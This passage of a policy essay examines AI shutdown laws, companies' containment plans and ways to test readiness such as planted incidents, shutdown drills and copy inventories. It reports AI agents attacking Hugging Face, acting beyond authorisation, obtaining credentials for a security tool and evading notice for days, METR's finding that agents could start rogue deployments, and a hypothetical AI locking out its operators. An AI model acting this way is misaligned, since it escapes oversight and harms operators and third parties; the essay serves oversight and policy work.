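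This gives Chinese companies and officials a shared procedure, which would save time in a crisis. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and developers to commit to safety measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works roughly this way. Under it, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs more protection, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

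### When an incident becomes an emergency

All these powers depend on someone deciding that an incident is serious enough to use them. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. The 2026 bills include some numbers, but the word "impending" still leaves the Commerce Secretary to judge how likely a disaster is and how soon it might come.

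A stock exchange avoids that judgement by measuring an index. Officials could similarly decide in advance that certain events they can check, such as an agent gaining administrator control of another company's servers, justify a pause. They then wouldn't need to estimate the chance of catastrophe during the incident. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* argues that a shutdown power works only if someone can identify in real time that a model has crossed the threshold.

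Officials would then have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). An order to block one account goes to a developer, while an order to disconnect a building goes to whoever runs it. Having those people's phone numbers beforehand would save hours.

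A shutdown order doesn't guarantee that anyone can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. That's mostly fair, but the Kill Switch Act does require companies to keep a working shutdown capability.

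### Objections to the power itself

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it disliked. Rozenshtein notes that the June order came while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a political motive, but it shows why a company might distrust the next order even if the danger were real.

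The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against misuse. The Commerce Department would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. But the department would run the developer's first hearing, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. June's restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without any judge considering whether the facts justified it. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who cited a different reason, such as export control, might be able to avoid these rules. Still, the government forced Anthropic's models offline without a shutdown law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove the danger of misuse.

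Attackers might also trigger the switch. Slashdot summarised a 2024 warning that a badly built remote switch for AI chips could become a target for criminals. An attacker who can shut down a model can hurt a hospital that depends on it. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues more broadly that fear of rogue AI comes from science fiction and makes for bad policy.

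Under the two bills, however, officials would send an order to a company, whose staff would carry it out. The government couldn't shut down a system remotely. An attacker could forge the order or break into the company's shutdown controls, so staff would need a way to confirm who sent it, and perhaps a second person's approval for the broadest shutdowns. Any company that can stop its own models already has controls that somebody could abuse. Bambauer and Nguyen's article opens with a harder problem, in which an AI system has changed the passwords and locked out its operators. A legal order would be useless then unless the company had kept a way to stop the system without those passwords.

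Klaassen and Frazier complain that nobody has made clear who may order a shutdown, what it would shut off or when it would be justified. The bills specify who decides, but they are much less clear about when a shutdown is justified. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every way that a future system might fail. It does little harm if an order lasts a day but a great deal if the order has no end date. The Kill Switch Act therefore awkwardly combines a very broad trigger with no time limit. Officials could more safely use a broad trigger for short pauses and require stronger evidence before each extension.

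An order may also come too late. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident, and officials can issue an order only after deciding that an incident has occurred. If harm doubled every day, it would grow about 33,000-fold in those 15 days. At that rate, it would grow eightfold even in the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act allows an outside verifier. In a fast incident, the company has to stop the system itself, and the government's power is mainly useful against a company that refuses. That power might also make refusal less common, since a company that expects an order the next day gains little by delaying.

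Finally, shutting down American models doesn't stop anyone else from building their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't prevent the spread of frontier AI through export controls. That is a strong objection to using shutdown orders to hold back foreign competitors. It is a weaker objection to stopping an American system that is misbehaving on American computers, because that prevents harm whatever other countries build. But if Washington often withdraws models for reasons customers can't check, more of them will move to foreign models it can't shut down.

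## How ready the companies are, and how readiness could be shown

To stop a fast incident on its own, a company needs a containment plan, which sets out in advance what its staff will do when one of its AI systems acts against its operators. OpenAI has published much of its plan since the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders know less about other companies' plans, and have little evidence about whether any of them would work.

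### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August, together with the company's technical report. They describe what should happen when a monitor reading a model's chain of thought detects something worrying:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. They can end the experiment themselves.
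3. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page, software that OpenAI was still building in August would end the test.

These targets allow about an hour between detection and a pause. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its agents. An hour is fast enough if harm doubles daily, because the harm would grow by only 3% in that time. But if harm doubled every five minutes, it would grow about 4,000-fold, and people would be too slow to respond. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

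The pause rule should also help when alerts arrive faster than staff can check them. Suppose a responder needs 20 minutes per alert and a group of agents sets off 30 at once. The responder can clear only one within half an hour. Staff following the rule should pause the other 29 sessions, which might otherwise keep running until someone checks them.

A lot depends on what staff count as a false alert. In a hacking test, they might dismiss an accurate report of hacking, as the on-call staff may have done on 27 June. OpenAI is writing a framework that will list which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity, which should settle many of these cases. It will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, which OpenAI's incident leaders overlooked in July. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

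The rules apply more widely than OpenAI's earlier monitoring did. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in a test, so the requirement would have covered the July tests. For OpenAI's more capable Astra models, it also covers all other tool use.

OpenAI repeated its plan for automatic shutdown in a letter to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar (2026) dates it to 31 August in his reply of 2 September.

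Casar called the letter insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released the agents' logs or answered many of his questions. He had asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits. The 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October are at best a partial answer. He had also asked about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied them in any document. The reports matter for the new rules because monitors can't page anyone while they are disconnected.

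A week later, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, and that changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit. OpenAI has provided more detail about its rules than evidence that they work.

### METR's assessment of four companies

How well a company must respond depends on what its agents could do if they escaped its control. METR studied this between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI.

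In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them robust enough to withstand a serious effort to find and stop them.

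That is only reassuring if the company makes the effort, because even a fragile rogue deployment can last a long time if nobody is looking for it. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took eight days to notice, began less than four months after METR's assessment period ended. OpenAI had started the agents behind the attack itself, so they weren't a clear example of a rogue deployment, but they were doing things nobody had authorised.

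METR also warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The first assessment provides little information about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

The companies couldn't veto the report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without readers being told, at any point before it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

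METR admits that it needs good relationships with these companies and that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is useful evidence about the industry in early 2026, but readers can't use it to tell which company was best prepared.

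### Grades for what companies publish

Guidelight AI Standards, a group that assesses AI companies' safety practices, did compare companies in August 2026. It scored five of them from 0 to 5 on six practices, using only public material:

- logging what AI systems do
- showing how well monitors work
- requiring approval before risky actions
- halting systems automatically
- letting outsiders review safety work
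- having a containment plan.

None of the scores was above 3. Containment plans did worst, with an average of 1.2.

Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026), a technology blog article, points out that many news reports misleadingly presented the containment scores as the overall ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place overall, but on containment OpenAI came first with a 3, while Anthropic and Meta were at the bottom. If the average containment score for all five companies was 1.2, the other four averaged only 0.75.

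One of Guidelight's criticisms was that Anthropic's August risk report doesn't mention limiting a model's deployment as a response to misalignment. The omission is odd because Anthropic showed in June that it can limit deployment, when it withdrew two public models within hours of a government order to restrict them. Outsiders can't learn from the report when the company would choose to limit deployment itself.

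The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks, published broader grades in July. The table compares them with Guidelight's grades for the same five companies, using figures from Digital Matters and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Guidelight, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Its grade for safety frameworks | Its grade for existential safety |
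|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.50 out of 5) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.50) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google | D+ (1.50) | C | C | D |
| xAI | D- (0.83) | F | D | F |
| Meta | F (0.67) | D+ | C- | F |

The two sets of grades agree on the top three companies but not on the order of Meta and xAI. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, so neither independently confirms the other.

A company with a low grade for published evidence may still be prepared, as several told Guidelight that they had measures they hadn't disclosed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed containment plan could help an attacker, or a model trained on it, get around the plan. But a company can publish who has the authority to stop a model, how quickly they must decide and how often staff practise, while keeping the location of its sensors secret. Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, who used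 to work on safety at OpenAI, said he "was surprised by how little the AI companies have said" about handling a serious escape.

A high grade can mislead too, because a well-written plan may fail the first time anyone uses it. Grades also go out of date. Guidelight's were public by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its new rules. OpenAI might score higher now, because the rules would improve its written plan whether or not its staff followed them.

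*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers a reason why containment gets less attention. Companies' policies concentrate on preventing failures, through measures such as capability tests, and neglect what to do when prevention fails. A better response would protect everyone, but the company that builds it pays for it, so companies invest too little. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations make commitments in advance and agree on shared procedures. For AI, that might mean each company keeping a contact at every other company who can be reached at night. When OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, neither company knew it should be talking to the other.

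### Weaker promises to pause

A company could also promise to stop development if its models became too dangerous, even if none had misbehaved yet. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

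The seven reviewers may have interpreted ambiguous changes harshly, since several of them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, a French developer that got an F, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. Neither point explains why four companies would change their pledges in the same direction. Competition is a more likely explanation, since a company that pauses loses more when rivals are close behind.

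Many of the pledges were weakly worded from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts slightly more risk because the others have, they can all end up accepting far more risk than they did at first without breaking their own rules.

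Yet companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) lists a temporary pause in some of Anthropic's training among that week's news. These pauses are better evidence that the companies are willing to stop than a pledge would be, because they gave something up by stopping. However, OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment, which is weaker evidence that it would pause over an ambiguous alert that nobody outside the company had heard about.

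A legal requirement would be harder to drop than a pledge. On 22 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had opposed in 2025, so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. As Digital Matters notes, OpenAI may have learned from its own failure, or it may want to shape the rule before someone less friendly writes it. Either way, the amendment would also make its competitors pay for monitoring.

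### Planted incidents

A company could show its readiness much better by testing its response than by describing it. One way is to plant a harmless incident and see how long the staff take to find and stop it. An outside tester might take a recorded session in which an agent appears to be copying files it shouldn't, and insert it among the thousands that a monitor reads. The people on call wouldn't know it was a test.

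The tester would record when the first sign appeared, when the monitor raised an alert, when a person read it, when someone with authority heard about it, and when the session stopped. A single exercise would then test four of the five premises together, including whether they tend to fail at the same time. Planted incidents can't test the first premise, though, because the tester supplies the signs and a real system might not leave any.

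The test also doesn't depend on whether a model suspects it is being tested, because the misbehaviour is already in the recording and only the staff and the monitors have to be fooled.

A few successes wouldn't prove much. If a company fails to respond in time with probability *f*, it will still pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible:

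| Planted incidents, all stopped in time | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The tests also have to vary. Anthropic's monitoring missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, and testing it on 300 versions of an attack it could detect would not have revealed those misses. Outsiders should therefore design at least some of the incidents and place them in training and testing as well as in the coding sessions that companies monitor most closely.

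The slowest response matters more than the typical one. If staff stop 19 planted incidents in an hour each and take eight days to stop the twentieth, the median is still one hour. A company that published only the median would hide a delay as long as OpenAI's in July.

Frequent tests could lead staff to assume that the next alert is a test too. The tester can reduce this risk by telling staff that an alert was a test only after they have paused the session, so that they have to treat every alert as real.

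OpenAI says in its technical report that it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. These can show that an alarm goes off, but the company also needs to know whether its staff respond. Staff response was the bigger problem in the weeks before the July attack.

### Shutdown drills and a count of the copies

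A shutdown drill tests the last step more thoroughly. The company picks a model family without warning, orders staff to stop it, and times them until the last copy is off. Timing only the first stop would make the shutdown look much faster than it was. In July, OpenAI began stopping its agents within six hours of the alert but took ten days to find the last known copy.

Full drills on public models would be expensive. In the earlier example of a model worth $300 million a day to its developer and customers, a one-hour shutdown would cost $12.5 million. A company could run such drills rarely, perhaps moving customers to another model first, and practise more often on internal work, where it would only lose computing time and inconvenience some researchers. Some drills should take place at night or on a holiday. In others, staff should work without their usual security tools, because OpenAI's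 agents obtained credentials for one of those tools on 19 July.

Regular testing is normal in other industries, including at nuclear plants and stock exchanges. Digital Matters compares AI companies with ordinary web-hosting and payment firms, which must respond to incidents within fixed deadlines and test their plans every year.

A shutdown drill can't show that every copy has stopped unless the company knows how many copies it has. An auditor could check the company's register of copies much as accountants check a warehouse's stock. The auditor would pick entries from the register and look for those copies to see whether the records are accurate, then search the storage systems for copies missing from the register.

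The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many copies neither search found. Suppose the register lists 480 copies, an independent scan finds 400, and 388 are on both lists. The register therefore contains 97% of the copies in the scan. If it contains the same share of all copies, the total is about

480 × 400 / 388 ≈ 495.

The register and the scan together list 492 different copies (480 + 400 − 388), so about three are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. A copy hidden from the register is more likely to be hidden from the scan too, so more than three could be missing. The method also can't count stolen copies on machines the auditor can't search.

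### Staff who can stop work

Even with good tools, a responder may hesitate to interrupt an important training run at three in the morning. OpenAI lets the staff it pages end an experiment, but it hasn't said how it treats someone who ends one unnecessarily.

A company could publish how often staff paused work, how many of those pauses turned out to be unnecessary, and how long each decision to pause took. Some unnecessary pauses would be a good sign. If a large company reported none in a year, its staff might be waiting for near certainty before pausing, or its monitors might be finding nothing.

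An auditor could hold anonymous interviews with the people on call and check whether those who had paused work later lost promotions or bonuses. The interviews would be especially useful at OpenAI after its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

### What the planned audits would check

Outside audits are coming, but they may not cover how ready the companies are to notice and shut down a dangerous AI system. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the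 companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. That is a reasonable way to start quickly, but a company might hire a firm that is good at reviewing documents and then need one that can search a computing cluster for stray copies of a model. The standards could require planted incidents, shutdown drills and an inventory. If they require only a response plan, OpenAI could probably meet them with what it published in August.

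Illinois's audits will be compulsory from 2028, so a company won't be able to withdraw silently, as it could have from METR's assessment. The auditor will check whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework. If the company has committed in its framework to two unannounced shutdown drills a year, the auditor can ask for the results. But if it has written only that it "may consider" a pause, the auditor has little to check, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with precise commitments.

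| Evidence | White House accord | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted incidents | Depends on the January standards | Only if the company's framework promises them |
| Timed shutdown drills | Depends on the January standards | Only if the company's framework promises them |
| Inventory of copies | Depends on the January standards | The auditor could ask for one if it was relevant to a promise in the framework |
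| Staff free to stop work | Depends on the January standards | The law protects some whistleblowers, but that is different from authority to pause a model |

Under both arrangements, the developer hires its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported in July that a bill in the House would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors. Accreditation could exclude incompetent firms, but the developer would still hire the auditor. Having a regulator assign the auditor would remove more of the pressure to be lenient.

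Measured times are also harder to soften than written judgements. An auditor can call a poor escalation procedure "developing", but if a drill took ten days to reach the last copy, the auditor can only report that number or omit it. The January standards could require companies to publish these times.
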